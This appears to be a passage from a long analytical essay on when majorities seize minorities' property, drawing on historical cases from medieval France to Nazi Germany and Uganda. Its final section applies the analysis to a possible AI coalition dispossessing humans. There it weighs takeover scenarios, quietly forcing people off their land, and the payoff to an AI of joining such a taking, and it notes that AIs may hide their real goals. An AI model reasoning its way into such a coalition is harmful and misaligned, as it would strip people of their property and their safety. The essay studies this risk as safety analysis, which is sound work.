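Muslim traders in India's medieval ports met all these conditions. The yearly pilgrimage to Mecca supported a huge textile market that was effectively closed to Hindus. Nobody could steal the network of contacts behind it, and no local group was large enough to build another. Since any Muslim could follow the pilgrimage routes, the traders competed with each other and had to offer local people better terms. In 1528, a Muslim cleric on the Malabar coast wrote that Hindu rulers refrained from oppressing Muslims because Muslims brought trade, although they were less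 than a tenth of the population.

Jha then compared these ports with other towns. Between 1850 and 1950, two centuries after Europeans had broken the Muslims' hold on overseas trade, the former ports were five times less prone to Hindu–Muslim riots. From 1950 to 1995 they were still about half as prone. They were also poorer and more mixed than similar towns, so people would usually expect them to be more violent.

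Muslim traders may have settled in places that were already tolerant, so Jha looked at towns that became ports because the medieval coastline gave them a natural harbour. These towns showed a similar reduction in violence. So did ports that had silted up and lost their shipping, but modern ports did not. The peace is therefore unlikely to have come from a general effect of living by the sea or from later trade.

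Skilled crafts give a further check on the theory. Outsiders' skills protected them only if insiders were buying what they made. In medieval towns away from the coast, Hindu and Muslim artisans were more likely to compete for the same patrons, and towns with skilled crafts later had more violence. In the ports, the two groups had reason to specialise, and ports with skilled crafts had even less violence than other ports.

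A town can be free of riots while its courts or tax officials expropriate a minority. Jha's results do show that useful trade can leave habits and organisations that last for centuries. The Bohras of Surat, a Muslim trading community, still specialise in businesses that many Hindus avoid, and pay for clinics that non-Bohras also use. But this kind of tolerance took a long time to build, and a coalition that has just found a substitute for the outsiders' work may have no such habits to restrain it. An assessor should therefore ask both how much insiders need the outsiders today and how soon they could do without them.

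### Why men gave up control of their wives' property

When a woman married under English common law, her movable property and wages became her husband's. He also controlled her land and kept its income. In return, he had to support her. Unmarried women and widows could own property, so the boundary was between wives and everyone else, but only women could lose property under these rules.

Few boundaries could do better on the tests so far than the one between husbands and wives. Everyone could see it, husbands could not become wives, and men controlled the courts and legislatures. Wives' exclusion lasted for centuries, during which men's property in England became fairly secure. I know of no reason to think that husbands saw their wives' position as a warning about their own. This is good evidence that people can live with a severe exception to property rights without fearing that it will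 spread.

Men nevertheless ended husbands' legal power over their wives in the nineteenth century, before most women could vote. To explain this, the economists Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt proposed in 2009 that a man gained as a husband from power over his wife but might lose as a father from other men's power over his daughters. He also cared about his grandchildren, whose schooling depended on decisions made in other households.

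Doepke and Tertilt assume that mothers care more than fathers about their children's welfare, so families spend more on education when wives have more say. This matters little when schooling adds nothing to what people can earn. As economic change makes education more valuable, men lose more by leaving these decisions to other husbands, and at some point a majority prefers to give all wives rights.

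Suppose a reform giving women property rights would end a man's control of his wife's property, which is worth 10 to him. His daughter would gain 10 from the reform, and he values her gains at 60% of his own, so her gain is worth 6 to him. If better schooling for his grandchildren is worth another 2, he gains 8 and loses 10, so he opposes the reform. If the schooling is worth 5 to him instead, he gains 11 and supports it.

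He would like it even better if the law exempted only his household, since he would then gain the 11 and keep the 10. Every other man would want the same exemption. That is why, in this account, men could not get what they wanted by treating their own wives generously. They needed a general law, and each had to accept it in his own household to get it for his daughter.

The dates fit this explanation fairly well in England. Parliament gave wives control of their earnings and some other property in 1870, and extended this to nearly all their property in 1882. It also passed a major law to expand elementary schooling in 1870 and made attendance compulsory in 1880. Women first voted in national elections in 1918, so female voters cannot have forced the property reforms.

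The early American laws fit less well. Mississippi passed one of the first in 1839, when it was a farming state with slavery and little public schooling. Much of that law concerned slaves whom wives owned, and it left husbands to manage them. It came soon after the financial panic of 1837 and protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, so a husband in debt could gain from it even if he gave no thought to his daughters or to education. New York's laws of 1848 and 1860, the second of which covered wages, are closer to what Doepke and Tertilt set out to explain.

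The timing of the reforms does little to distinguish their theory from others, because many things changed at once. Cities grew, more women earned wages, and English families began to have fewer children around the time of the main reforms. Women also campaigned for the reforms, and petitions reached Parliament in 1856. In 1867, Parliament gave the vote to many working men. Rich fathers could already use a trust to protect a daughter's property from her husband, but most of the new voters could not afford one, which would explain support for a general law even if schooling had nothing to do with it.

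The use of trusts is still good evidence for the part of the theory about daughters, because fathers paid lawyers to keep property from their sons-in-law long before the law changed. We have less reason to be confident about the part about education. Comparing the votes of legislators with and without daughters would test the first part more directly, and comparing places where schooling became valuable at different times would test the second.

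Whichever explanation is right, men gave up control of women's property without first having to fear for their own. They had close female relatives, and so did each new generation of men. Insiders with no children, partners or friends among the outsiders would lack this reason to change the rule, however much the economy changed.

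## Step five: compare with past cases of selective expropriation

English wives went without property for centuries while their husbands' property became more secure. In other cases the takers later turned on people who had thought themselves safe. An assessor can ask the same four questions about each case: how clear the boundary was, whether insiders' property stayed secure, whether the taking spread, and what the takers lost by it.

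The answers depend on who counts as an insider, and someone who already knows the outcome can easily choose a definition that fits it. If a king robs Jewish moneylenders and then Christian ones, a historian can say that he crossed a religious boundary or that he kept to moneylenders. Both descriptions fit the facts, but a Christian moneylender who had relied on the religious boundary lost his money. The boundary to test is therefore the one that people relied on at the time to keep them safe.

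### Slavery in the United States

American slaveholders took people's labour, their children's labour and their right to own anything. The rules described in step three settled nearly all doubtful cases, so the boundary was about as clear as legislators could make it.

White owners' property was secure by the standards of the time. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In Dred Scott (1857), the Supreme Court relied on the same amendment to rule that Congress could not ban slavery from the western territories, so the law that protected insiders' property also protected what they had taken from enslaved people.

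In the two centuries after 1662, slavery did not spread to poor white people, even though rich planters dominated most southern legislatures. It did threaten free black people. In 1859 Arkansas ordered its free black residents to leave by the start of 1860 or face enslavement. The legislators drew the boundary by colour, so a free black farmer who thought it ran between slaves and free people would have been wrong.

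Slaveholders also had little need to look for new victims, because slaves and their descendants kept producing. The proceeds never ran out, as in Abbink and Doğan's experiment.

The white population eventually divided along a second boundary, between North and South. The Civil War killed more than 600,000 people, and southern owners lost slaves they had valued at roughly $3 billion. Outside Washington, D.C., they received no compensation. Yet most of those who had lost land to the Union army got it back after a presidential pardon. The property they lost for good was mainly what they had taken from outsiders, which suggests that such gains are less secure than insiders' other property.

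A sharp boundary can help the outsiders coordinate too. Guive points to Haiti, where former slaves won independence from France and their ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered all the French killed in 1804. French planters had used the line between free and slave for generations, and the slaves could see it just as well.

### The seizure of Native American land

The United States acquired most of its territory from Native American nations by purchase, pressure, fraud and war. White landowners did not conclude from this that their own deeds were worthless, and many of those deeds existed only because of the taking.

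Judges helped keep the two kinds of title separate. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that Native nations could occupy their land but could sell it only to the government. One side claimed land through white buyers who had bought it directly from Native sellers, and lost to a man whose title came from the federal government. An insider could therefore lose land if he had acquired it from outsiders.

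The Cherokees of Georgia had done much to resemble their white neighbours. Many were settled farmers, and in 1827 the nation adopted a written constitution, but Georgia still treated them as outsiders. It imposed its own laws on their land and gave the land to white citizens by lottery. In 1835 a small Cherokee faction signed a treaty that surrendered the territory for $5 million, and in 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokees to go west, a removal in which thousands died.

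Some insiders objected. Georgia imprisoned Samuel Worcester, a white missionary, for living among the Cherokees without a state licence. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour, holding that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the Cherokees still lost their land. Worcester suffered for siding with the victims, as did the beneficiaries who resisted in Cason and Mui's experiment.

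Guive argues that removal was a mistake even from the takers' point of view, though this is disputed. President Jefferson's earlier policy had been to persuade Native Americans to give up hunting for modern farming, which needs far less land, so that the government could acquire the rest without harming them. Guive thinks this was working well for the Cherokees. In his account, President Jackson abandoned the policy out of racist ideology and because the government had too few police to keep white intruders out. Other tribes then had less reason to take American offers seriously, which made the later wars more costly.

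A coalition that breaks its word to one group of outsiders may find it harder to bargain with the next, a drawback that step four did not include.

Guive gives no figures, and the costs of removal fell on different people from those who gained. Suppose Georgians gain land worth 100, removal costs the federal government 40, and the loss of trust adds 80 to the cost of later wars. The country as a whole loses 20, but Georgians still gain if they bear less than five sixths of the costs. A coalition can therefore take from outsiders even when this makes the coalition poorer, if the members who profit have enough influence. It is also hard to say how much trust removal destroyed, since tribes had seen broken promises before, and the government went on signing treaties until 1871.

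The taking of land spread from one Native nation to another but never to white landowners as a group. It lasted a long time because there was always more land on the other side of the boundary. Between 1887 and 1934, a policy of dividing tribal land into private plots helped reduce Native holdings from about 138 million acres to 48 million.

Guive considers the British colonisation of Tasmania the most plausible example of a total expropriation that clearly benefited the expropriators. The colonists were far stronger, and in his account the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. If that is right, the British broke no treaty and lost little trade.

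### Medieval kings and their lenders

Medieval kings often refused to repay loans or seized their lenders' property, which historians usually explained by the kings' need for money. Veitch (1986), in *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State*, asked why anyone had lent to them. He treated the relationship as a self-enforcing agreement, in which each side can tell whether the other has cheated, the only remedy is to end the relationship, and each side keeps to the terms only while continuing is worth more than stopping. A king therefore turns on a group once he expects to gain less from its future services than from robbing it.

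Barzel (1992), in *Confiscation by the Ruler*, objects that if the king were bound to repudiate his debts one day, lenders could foresee it and nobody would keep lending to him indefinitely. Barzel argues that Jewish lenders in England instead lent mainly to the king's subjects, and that the king taxed the interest.

Suppose Jewish lenders have £1,000 out on loan and the king can tax them £200 a year. If he seized the £1,000 and invested it in his own projects at 12%, he would earn only £120 a year, so he does better by continuing to tax the lenders. If competitors then force interest rates down until he can collect only £80 a year in tax, he does better by seizing the loans.

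This roughly matches what happened. In the later twelfth century, English kings may have raised about £3,000 a year from Jews, who usually charged 43% interest. Italian lenders began to arrive in 1223, and the king does not seem to have taxed their loans. In 1239 Henry III demanded a third of the Jews' movable property, and more levies followed. Veitch cites a rough estimate that by 1274 all the Jews in England owned no more than £6,000, equal to only two years of their earlier payments. Edward I expelled them in 1290.

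Barzel describes his evidence as spotty and says he formed one of his six predictions after learning the facts. Still, the religious boundary was as clear in 1150 as in 1250, so it cannot explain why the king began confiscating when he did. The boundary determined who was vulnerable, and the arrival of substitutes probably influenced the timing.

#### Philip IV of France

Philip IV needed money in 1306 to restore the value of his coinage. In June he ordered the arrest of France's Jews, perhaps 100,000 people, and gave them a month to leave. He auctioned their property and collected the debts that Christians owed them.

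Mechoulan (2004), in *The Expulsion of the Jews from France in 1306*, compares the proceeds with the taxes that Philip gave up. All amounts are in livres, and future sums are discounted at 12% a year:

- The seizure brought the king at least 136,000.
- Jews had paid at most about 15,000 a year in ordinary taxes. Over the nine years from 1306 to Philip's death in 1314, this would have been worth about 90,000.
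- The same taxes paid for ever would have been worth 140,000.

Mechoulan concludes that the seizure was profitable over any sensible period. His lower bound for the proceeds is slightly below the value of taxes paid forever, and he reached it partly by assuming that two districts with poor records each yielded as much as Toulouse. But he chose cautious figures throughout, and the historian William Jordan thinks the crown received around a million.

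Much of the wealth never reached the king. Jordan guesses that middlemen kept 30–40% of it. Some of this was theft, but Philip also had to leave a share to local lords, churchmen and cities. Rouen proved in court that the houses of its Jews belonged to the city. Royal clerks were still pursuing small debts in 1337.

Mechoulan doubts that the seizure frightened Christian owners, because Jews had a special legal status and Philip was already so notorious for arbitrary taxes that people learned little new about him from it. This inference is reasonable, but Mechoulan has no direct measure of the owners' fears. Christian lenders did raise their interest rates after the expulsion. Mechoulan attributes this to the loss of competition, but frightened lenders would also have raised their rates.

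Some Christians would have been right to worry. Philip raised taxes on the clergy and in 1307 arrested the Templars, a Christian military order that had become his main creditor. Italians had earlier replaced Jews as collectors of royal taxes, which made the Jews easier to do without. But Philip also expelled the Lombards, who were Italian merchants and bankers, because he preferred banishing his Christian bankers to repaying them.

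Anyone who thought the seizure of 1306 was about religion therefore misjudged who was at risk. The victims also had money, and several had claims on the king. Observers cannot tell from a single seizure which of the victims' features made them targets (see step two).

Robbing the Jews did not necessarily lead Philip to rob the others. He was short of money both before and after 1306, and he might have attacked Christian lenders sooner if there had been no Jews to rob. Mechoulan also thinks it far from clear that Philip destroyed the Templars for their money, since he eventually handed their treasure to another religious order.

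Philip's successors used the old group boundary to take from Jews again. In 1315 Louis X let them return for 22,500 livres plus 10,000 a year, and claimed two thirds of any old debts they recovered. Philip V took another 75,000 livres from them in 1321, and Charles IV expelled them the following year.

### Nazi Germany

The best measurements of how selective exclusion harmed insiders come from Germany. *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, 2021) uses the names of people in about 30,000 senior positions at 655 firms listed on the Berlin Stock Exchange. People of Jewish origin held 15.8% of these positions in 1932, although Jews were only 0.8% of the population. Their share fell by about a third in 1933 and was almost zero by 1938.

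Private firms dismissed Jewish employees before 1938, although no law required them to. Some also dismissed Christians with a single Jewish grandparent, who were not legally Jews under the 1935 decree described in step three. Employers therefore enforced a wider boundary than the one officials later wrote down, and a manager who trusted a narrow definition could lose his job.

Firms that had employed Jewish managers lost, on average, 22% of their senior managers. Their share prices fell by about 10% relative to firms that had employed none and had not recovered by 1943. Their dividends fell by about 7.5%. Prices fell only at firms that had relied on their Jewish managers for university education or for connections to other companies, so losing these managers probably caused the damage. Huber and colleagues found a similar effect among firms that the government favoured.

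The dismissals reduced the combined market value of the listed firms by about 1.8% of a year's national product, a one-time loss equal to about a week of national output. A government that cared about its goal could easily bear a loss of this size. The estimate leaves out unlisted firms, universities, hospitals and courts. It also covers only the loss of managers, so it excludes what the state and private buyers gained by seizing Jewish property and what the economy lost when Jewish owners were gone.

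If investors had feared that other owners would be next, the shares of unaffected firms should have fallen too. Huber and colleagues looked for such effects within regions and industries and found only small negative ones that could have been due to chance. This mildly supports the boundary argument. But they estimate losses by comparing firms with one another, so they would miss a fear that lowered every share price in Germany by the same amount.

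Shares of firms that the public regarded as Jewish, by contrast, fell only after 1935 and had recovered by 1943, when non-Jews had taken over all of the firms. Investors seem to have expected the same factories to be safe once insiders owned them, although wartime controls on the stock market make the last prices hard to interpret.

Most other German businessmen kept their firms, but belonging to the majority did not guarantee protection. The regime seized trade unions' property in May 1933. That year it also forced the aircraft maker Hugo Junkers to give up his patents and control of his companies. Fritz Thyssen, a steel magnate who had helped to finance the Nazi party, lost his property after he broke with the regime in 1939. The regime also took property from Roma and, on a vast scale, from people in the countries it occupied.

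Guive uses the pastor Martin Niemöller to show how an insider can misjudge a boundary. Niemöller supported Hitler at first and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. He had thought the boundary was religious, but the government based it on ancestry.

The Nazis had announced several of their enemies before they took power, so their choice of targets, unlike Philip's, does not look like a search for the next source of money. An insider could have learned more about who might be next by reading the Nazi programme than by studying how clearly the Nazis had defined a Jew.

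### Uganda in 1972

Uganda's Asians made up less than 1% of the population in 1972. Huber and colleagues cite BBC figures that Asians owned 90% of businesses and paid 90% of taxes. The figures are very rough, but nobody doubts that Asians dominated trade.

Idi Amin, who had seized power the year before, gave them 90 days to leave. His first announcement applied to people with foreign passports, but officials then rejected the papers of many Asians who claimed Ugandan citizenship. As in Germany, the boundary appeared to depend on legal status but turned out to depend on ancestry. Soldiers and other supporters of the regime received many of the shops and factories.

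African Ugandans had more to fear after the expulsion, but their fear may have had other causes. In September 1972, while Asians were still leaving, armed men dragged the chief justice from his court, and he never returned. Later that year, Amin also took over British-owned companies. Soldiers robbed and killed throughout his rule. But the expulsion cannot have started the violence, because Amin had begun killing soldiers from two northern peoples, the Acholi and the Langi, in 1971.

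The economic decline of the following years is no better a test, because the departure of the people with credit, suppliers and experience would have reduced production even if African owners had not been too frightened to invest. To separate the two causes, a researcher could compare African-owned farms and workshops that had depended on Asian traders with others that had not. If fear was the main cause, both groups should have cut their investment, whereas lost trade should have hurt the first group much more.

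Many people who received Asian property also failed to keep it. In the 1990s, a later government returned thousands of buildings and businesses to their former owners. As in the American South, what was taken was less secure than other property.

### Growth with property rights for some in Mexico

An economy can grow for decades even if the government protects only some owners. *The Politics of Property Rights* (Haber, Razo and Maurer, 2003) explains that this is possible because the government gives favoured owners protection and unusually high profits, and the owners share those profits with people powerful enough to punish the government if it breaks its promise to the owners.

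Suppose a mine earns 100 a year and its owner pays 20 to a general whose troops control the province. A president who seized the mine would gain the 100, but the general would lose his 20 and might revolt. If a rival overthrows the president, the rival will need the general too. The owner can therefore trust the government not to seize his mine, even if he expects that government to fall.

Mexico is a good case for this theory because it had long periods of both stability and chaos. *The Politics of Property Rights* describes how Porfirio Díaz built a system of selective enforcement as dictator from 1876 to 1911, and how revolutions, civil wars, assassinations and coups followed until 1929. Haber and colleagues argue that the economy kept growing despite this turmoil because many of the enforcement arrangements survived each change of government.

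Mexican insiders were safe because of whom they paid, not because of a sharp group boundary, and outsiders might not have known who received the payments. A clear boundary is thus not the only way to make selective property rights credible. An insider should ask whether anyone else would lose income if someone robbed him, because if not, he depends on the boundary alone.

Under Díaz, many villages lost their common land to large estates, and villagers who wanted it back joined the revolution. The constitution of 1917 gave the government power to break up the estates. The government did this on a large scale in the 1930s and nationalised the foreign oil companies in 1938. Favoured owners had enjoyed decades of secure profits before they lost their protection.

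We also don't know how fast Mexico would have grown if everyone's property had been safe. Haber and colleagues show that selective enforcement need not lead to stagnation, but it could still have slowed growth.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Clarity of the boundary | Security of insiders' property | Spread of the taking | Cost to the takers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery in the United States | Very clear, with legal rules for mixed ancestry | High for two centuries | To free black people, not to whites | A civil war and the loss of the slaves |
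| Native American land | Clear, and reinforced by a separate kind of title | High, except for titles bought from Native sellers | From nation to nation | Wars and lost trust, of disputed size |
| France under Philip IV | Clear as to religion | Uncertain, and low for the king's creditors | To Lombards and Templars | Lost taxes, probably less than the proceeds |
| Nazi Germany | Clear to most people, disputed at the edges | Fairly high for owners who did not oppose the regime | To unions, opponents, Roma and occupied peoples | 1.8% of national product from lost managers alone |
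| Uganda from 1972 | Clear as to ancestry, unclear as to citizenship | Low | To British firms and many Africans | Severe economic decline |
| Mexico, 1876–1929 | Unclear, since connections decided | High for favoured owners | Protection later failed for many of them | Revolution, and growth of unknown size forgone |

These cases show that expropriation does not always make the takers' own property insecure, since white Americans kept theirs safe through two centuries of slavery. But Philip's Christian bankers lost their claims, so a sharp boundary is not always enough to protect everyone on the safe side.

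The boundary was clear in both sets of cases, so its clarity does not explain why the outcomes differed. The insiders' power over the takers may explain more. White Americans had courts, elected legislatures and militias, while Philip, Hitler and Amin faced much weaker limits. This fits Weingast's argument in step four that people are safe when they can resist together. But the countries also differed in many other ways, and six cases are too few to separate the effects of those differences.

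### How often people leave a boundary unused

Every case above is well known because property was taken. Historians rarely write about the years in which a majority could have expropriated a minority and did not, so a collection of famous cases makes expropriation look far more common than it is.

Political scientists have tried to correct for this in studies of ethnic violence. In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996), Fearon and Laitin compared the number of violent conflicts between ethnic groups with the number that could have occurred. For African countries in the 1960s and 1970s, they found about one case a year for every 2,000 pairs of groups that might have fought. At that rate, if each year were independent of the last, a pair would have about a 2.5% chance of violence in fifty years.

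They attribute the peace partly to institutions that keep a quarrel between two people from spreading to their groups. Sometimes each group punishes its own troublemakers, and the other group doesn't intervene.

Having more boundaries does not seem to make a country more violent either. A later study, *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin 2003), found that ethnically or religiously diverse countries were no more likely to have significant civil violence than less diverse countries with similar average incomes. Guive likewise says that even most natural divisions of the world do not lead to war.

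This rarity is comforting for outsiders but less so for insiders who have just seen a taking. In step one, their suspicion of a coalition depended on how often a restrained one would have done the same. Suppose they start with a 10% suspicion that theirs is the kind that keeps taking, and restrained coalitions use such a boundary only 2.5% of the time. Their suspicion then rises to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.025) ≈ 0.82.

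The right figure depends on the group boundary. Rulers had already expelled Jews from the French royal domain in 1182, Brittany in 1240 and England in 1290, so Philip's expulsion had precedents and his subjects could learn less from it. Expropriation can also happen without violence, through courts and tax offices, and Lawson-Remer's indicators suggest that this is fairly common. The rate of violent expropriation is therefore probably too low for takings in general. It also includes many pairs in which neither group was strong enough to rob the other.

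An assessor can learn more from rulers who faced the same boundary at the same time and made different choices. In the years before 1306, some bishops and lords in southern France offered Jews lower taxes to attract them from King Philip's lands. These rulers were also Christians and could see the boundary as clearly as Philip did, but they had less power, and each Jewish family that moved to their lands was a new source of income.

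## Applying the steps to the boundary between AIs and humans

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson expressed an early hope that property law could protect humans from AIs. He compared living among robots far more capable than people to retiring abroad. A retiree has few skills to offer his new country, so he mostly needs its people to obey the law and respect his savings. Hanson hoped that robots would keep the peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves. People could then live comfortably on their investments, even if nobody wanted their work.

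The hope depends on the same law covering AIs and humans. A country can protect its citizens' property very well and still have a different rule for foreigners, and AIs could have a different rule for humans.

### An exchange in 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, published Bensinger, Howe and colleagues' *The Problem* (2025) as an introduction to the danger of human extinction. A commenter called Roko objected that no single AI would be able to take everything, because he expected many AI designs, grouped into competing firms. He argued that a cat-food company that tried to conquer the world to make more cat food would lose to rivals that worked on new flavours and to governments that specialise in stopping coups. An AI firm with similar ambitions would face every other AI firm, and all of them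 would want property to stay secure.

Roko accepted that AIs could exclude humans from their property system and treat them as humans treat farm animals. But he thought it would be very hard to reach such a system by small steps from the present one. He expected AIs to admit as many owners as possible, because a property system is more useful when more people accept it.

Another commenter replied that groups often take from weaker groups while respecting property among themselves. To do this, they need enough force and a marker that lets them act together against outsiders without turning on each other. The commenter gave American slavery as an example and thought the difference between AIs and humans would serve as a marker just as well.

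Roko answered that alliances rarely follow similarity. Germans and Englishmen were barely different, yet they fought each other and looked for allies among more distant peoples. This is a good reason to doubt that AIs will side with each other merely because they are AIs, but it doesn't make humans safe, because rival states can still take from the same outsiders. Britain and Germany both took land in Africa in the decades before they went to war in 1914.

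Other commenters pointed out that people take land from animals without making their own property less secure. Roko replied that the animals' weakness can't be the reason, because the police protect many humans who couldn't fight off a robber. Pensioners and people who live off investments keep their property without working. The others answered that people protect pensioners because they expect to grow old themselves, and that most people who cannot work have relatives who would object if someone robbed them. No AI expects to become human, and an AI may have no human relatives, so the example of pensioners is reassuring for humans only if AIs have some similar reason to care about them.

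Roko's point about small steps also has a weakness, because AIs could dispossess people without openly breaking any rule. Suppose a flat is worth 20,000 a year to the person who lives in it and 500,000 a year as space for computers. A land tax of 100,000 a year on AIs and humans alike would not alarm an AI that filled its land with computers, but it would force the person to sell.

### Taking eggs from a hen

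*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that an AI that robbed humans would not look like a thief to other AIs. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't conclude that he steals from people. AIs could likewise respect each other's property and ignore ours without contradicting themselves. The supplement adds that they would have a strong reason to prefer this, since they would otherwise have to pretend that humans, who are much slower and less intelligent, control almost everything on Earth.

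The comparison with hens works because farmers have always taken eggs. As the Bayesian example in step one showed, an act that every honest person commits is no evidence about a particular person's honesty. The first AI to rob humans would not be following any such custom. Hens have also never held titles in the same registers as farmers or lent them money. If AIs had spent decades buying from humans, borrowing from them and suing them in the same courts, an AI that robbed humans would be breaking a rule that other AIs had relied on. The comparison fits better if AIs never take part in human property law.

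### Guive's three alternatives

Guive argues that property rights hold because people need to coordinate, not because they have an instinct for property. He points out that hunter-gatherers expect a successful hunter to share his kill, and sometimes murder one who refuses. AIs would therefore not need human instincts to respect property. They would respect it as long as they would lose more than they gained by moving to a different focal point. Guive considers three focal points they might move to.

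#### Property for a single superintelligence

One AI might improve itself so quickly that it surpassed everyone else combined, and it would then have no other agents to reassure. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth have modelled this possibility with a quantity called *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is above 1, AI research makes progress faster and faster, while if it is below 1, progress gradually slows to a stop.

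Guive thinks *r* is about 50% likely to be above 1. But past progress also relied on more chips and data, and an explosion would leave too little time to add much of either. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at 5–10%, a personal guess based on estimates he calls extremely noisy. *If Anyone Builds It* treats the emergence of a single dominant AI as plausible but hard to predict.

#### Property for those who coordinate best

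AIs might be so good at acting together that they no longer needed property rights, or needed them only among themselves. Guive doubts this because even perfectly rational bargainers have trouble when they hold private information or cannot commit themselves to keep a promise. Two AIs could build a third to enforce their agreement, but one of them might hide a flaw in it. (If AIs could reliably read each other's intentions, they would need no boundary to tell them whom to trust.)

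He also doubts that a gap in skill would lead better coordinators to rob worse ones. Amazon organises hundreds of thousands of people and a man selling ice cream on the beach organises only himself, yet Amazon doesn't take his property. But the two share the same courts and police, which Amazon's staff and shareholders also rely on. Guive finds that gaps in sophistication led to rational expropriation mostly where the two groups did not share a legal system, so the example is reassuring only if AIs keep the legal system they now share with humans.

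#### Property for AIs as such

In response to the boundary argument, Guive says that wars of extermination usually come from irrational ideology or from threats that one side has to carry out to stay credible. He also asks why the world should divide into AIs and humans rather than into several coalitions that each contain both. Once humans are more obsolete, the coalitions might consist entirely of AIs.

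He sees little sign of an alien AI culture that would unite AIs against people, and finds most leading models' values closer to his own than the average human's are. Both observations are weak evidence of how AIs would act if they could win, because developers train current models to give answers that people approve of. A shared interest in what humans own would also be enough to unite an AI coalition, even without a strange culture or a hatred of humans.

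### Whether rights would blur the line

Guive argues that denying AIs all rights makes the division between AIs and humans more salient and leaves every AI with the same grievance and nothing to lose. An AI that earns wages and owns property has a stake in the system. Even an imaginary AI that wants only to make paper clips could work, invest its wages and buy paper clips, and might get more of them this way than by a risky revolt.

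Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a similar proposal with a different argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that present law traps humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by trying to disempower the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict greatly harms both. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. AIs and humans could then gain by trading with each other.

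Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on AIs wanting to pay for human work, such as maintaining data centres. Guive's does not, and he is willing to suppose that humans do no work and live off their investments. If AIs stop needing human labour, the gains from trade that Salib and Goldstein rely on will shrink, and the safety of human property will depend much more on whether AIs fear for their own.

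*Consider granting AIs freedom* adds that AIs without legal freedoms are at the mercy of whoever controls them, which gives them a reason to hide their real goals. With rights, they could bargain openly. But an AI that is allowed to own property and wants more than it can buy still has a reason to hide its goals. Rights would also give AIs money to spend on hardware and allies. Granting rights might therefore make a coalition of AIs less willing to attack but better able to win if it did.

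### Useful and useless

The reasons for leaving Alaskans alone may not apply to humans who do no work. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview for his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan said that his position is much like an Alaskan's, so he can easily imagine being next if Alaskans' property were taken. Property also gives people a reason to work and invest, but taking it from people who produce nothing wouldn't reduce their output. AIs could therefore draw an obvious line between those who do something useful and those who don't, and take only from the second group.

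Guive answered by imagining three grades of AI, ranked from A, the weakest, to C, the strongest. The A AIs are still useful when the humans lose their property. One day the A AIs will be obsolete too, but they will still own whatever they have saved. If the rule is that others may take from the useless, the A AIs will then be in the same position as the humans were. They can foresee this, so they have a reason to defend the humans now.

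The reply works only if AI progress continues after humans become obsolete. Filan found this plausible, though he could imagine designs eventually reaching a physical limit. Guive replied that economies also change through better ways of running companies, and even through passing fads. An AI that makes one product perfectly can lose its place when people want a different one.

AIs might avoid obsolescence through upgrades. Guive asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to improve, because designers can record how they trained an AI and can build it to accept changes, whereas the human brain did not evolve to be upgraded. If he is right, the A AIs could keep up while humans fell behind, so the A AIs would have much less reason to see the humans' fate as a warning.

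Guive also considered AIs that knew they would never become obsolete. They might still fear for the property of those they employ or trade with. Filan gave a hypothetical example in which such AIs do 60% of all work, weaker AIs do 40% and humans do none. If the strong AIs robbed the humans, the weaker AIs might go on strike or refuse to work for the same wages.

Filan objected that the strong AIs could then kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the computers they seized. Conquest would therefore be more tempting for AIs than for the other forty-nine states, which could not fill Alaska with copies of themselves. Guive replied that weaker AIs who saw the attack coming could destroy their computers, which are easier to ruin than land. The economy might also always need small, cheap models for repetitive work, and the winners would have to build new ones. Filan thought owners might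 protect valuable computers much better in future, and both regarded this as an open question.

### When the question does not arise

A group boundary can reassure insiders only if there are several of them, with separate interests and something to lose. This rules out a number of possible futures:

- One AI dominates everyone else. It has no allies to reassure, so it can take from humans whatever the boundary.
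- Many AIs exist but all work towards the same end. If Anyone Builds It counts them as one AI for this purpose, even if they run on millions of separate machines.
- AIs own nothing and don't expect to. They have no property of their own to fear for.
- AIs cannot win, even if they all join in.
- People can make sure, permanently, that AIs want what their makers want. Guive agreed in the interview that property rights would then do little for human safety.
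- An AI wants something that no bargain could give it. Guive's example is an AI with the goals of the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer.

The speed of change affects which of these futures is likely. Guive expects AIs to enter the economy gradually, because they are far better than people at some tasks but still worse at others. They would then spend years working with humans and owning property under human law. If a powerful society of AIs appeared suddenly, as British colonists did in Tasmania, it would have no reason to adopt that law. The rest of this section is about several AIs with separate interests that could defeat humans if they acted together.

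### The risk of being next

Guive's reply to Filan is strong against the boundary Filan proposed, since a rule that permits taking from the useless protects an AI only while it has work. But a rule that permits taking only from humans would protect an AI for as long as it existed, so an AI that trusted this rule could help rob the humans, retire, and keep its savings. The fear of obsolescence therefore gives AIs a reason to prefer the boundary between AIs and humans to the one between useful and useless, though it does not by itself give them a reason to respect human property.

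Both rules have the same first victims, which helps Guive's argument. If humans have stopped working, an A AI that sees them lose everything can't tell whether they lost it for being human or for being useless. The C AIs can promise that only humans will ever be at risk, but they would make the same promise under either rule.

Suppose an A AI expects to become obsolete in ten years with savings of 100, worth about 61 today at an interest rate of 5%. If it thinks the two rules are equally likely, taking part costs it about 31, so it should join only if its share of the humans' property is worth more than that. If it is 90% sure that the rule is about being human, the cost falls to about 6.

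The humans' wealth is just as important. Under the acceptance rule in step one, even an AI that strongly fears being next could gain on average by joining the coalition if AIs become able to win while humans still own 90% of everything. This fear therefore protects humans least when they are richest, which may be early on, before AIs have had time to save much.

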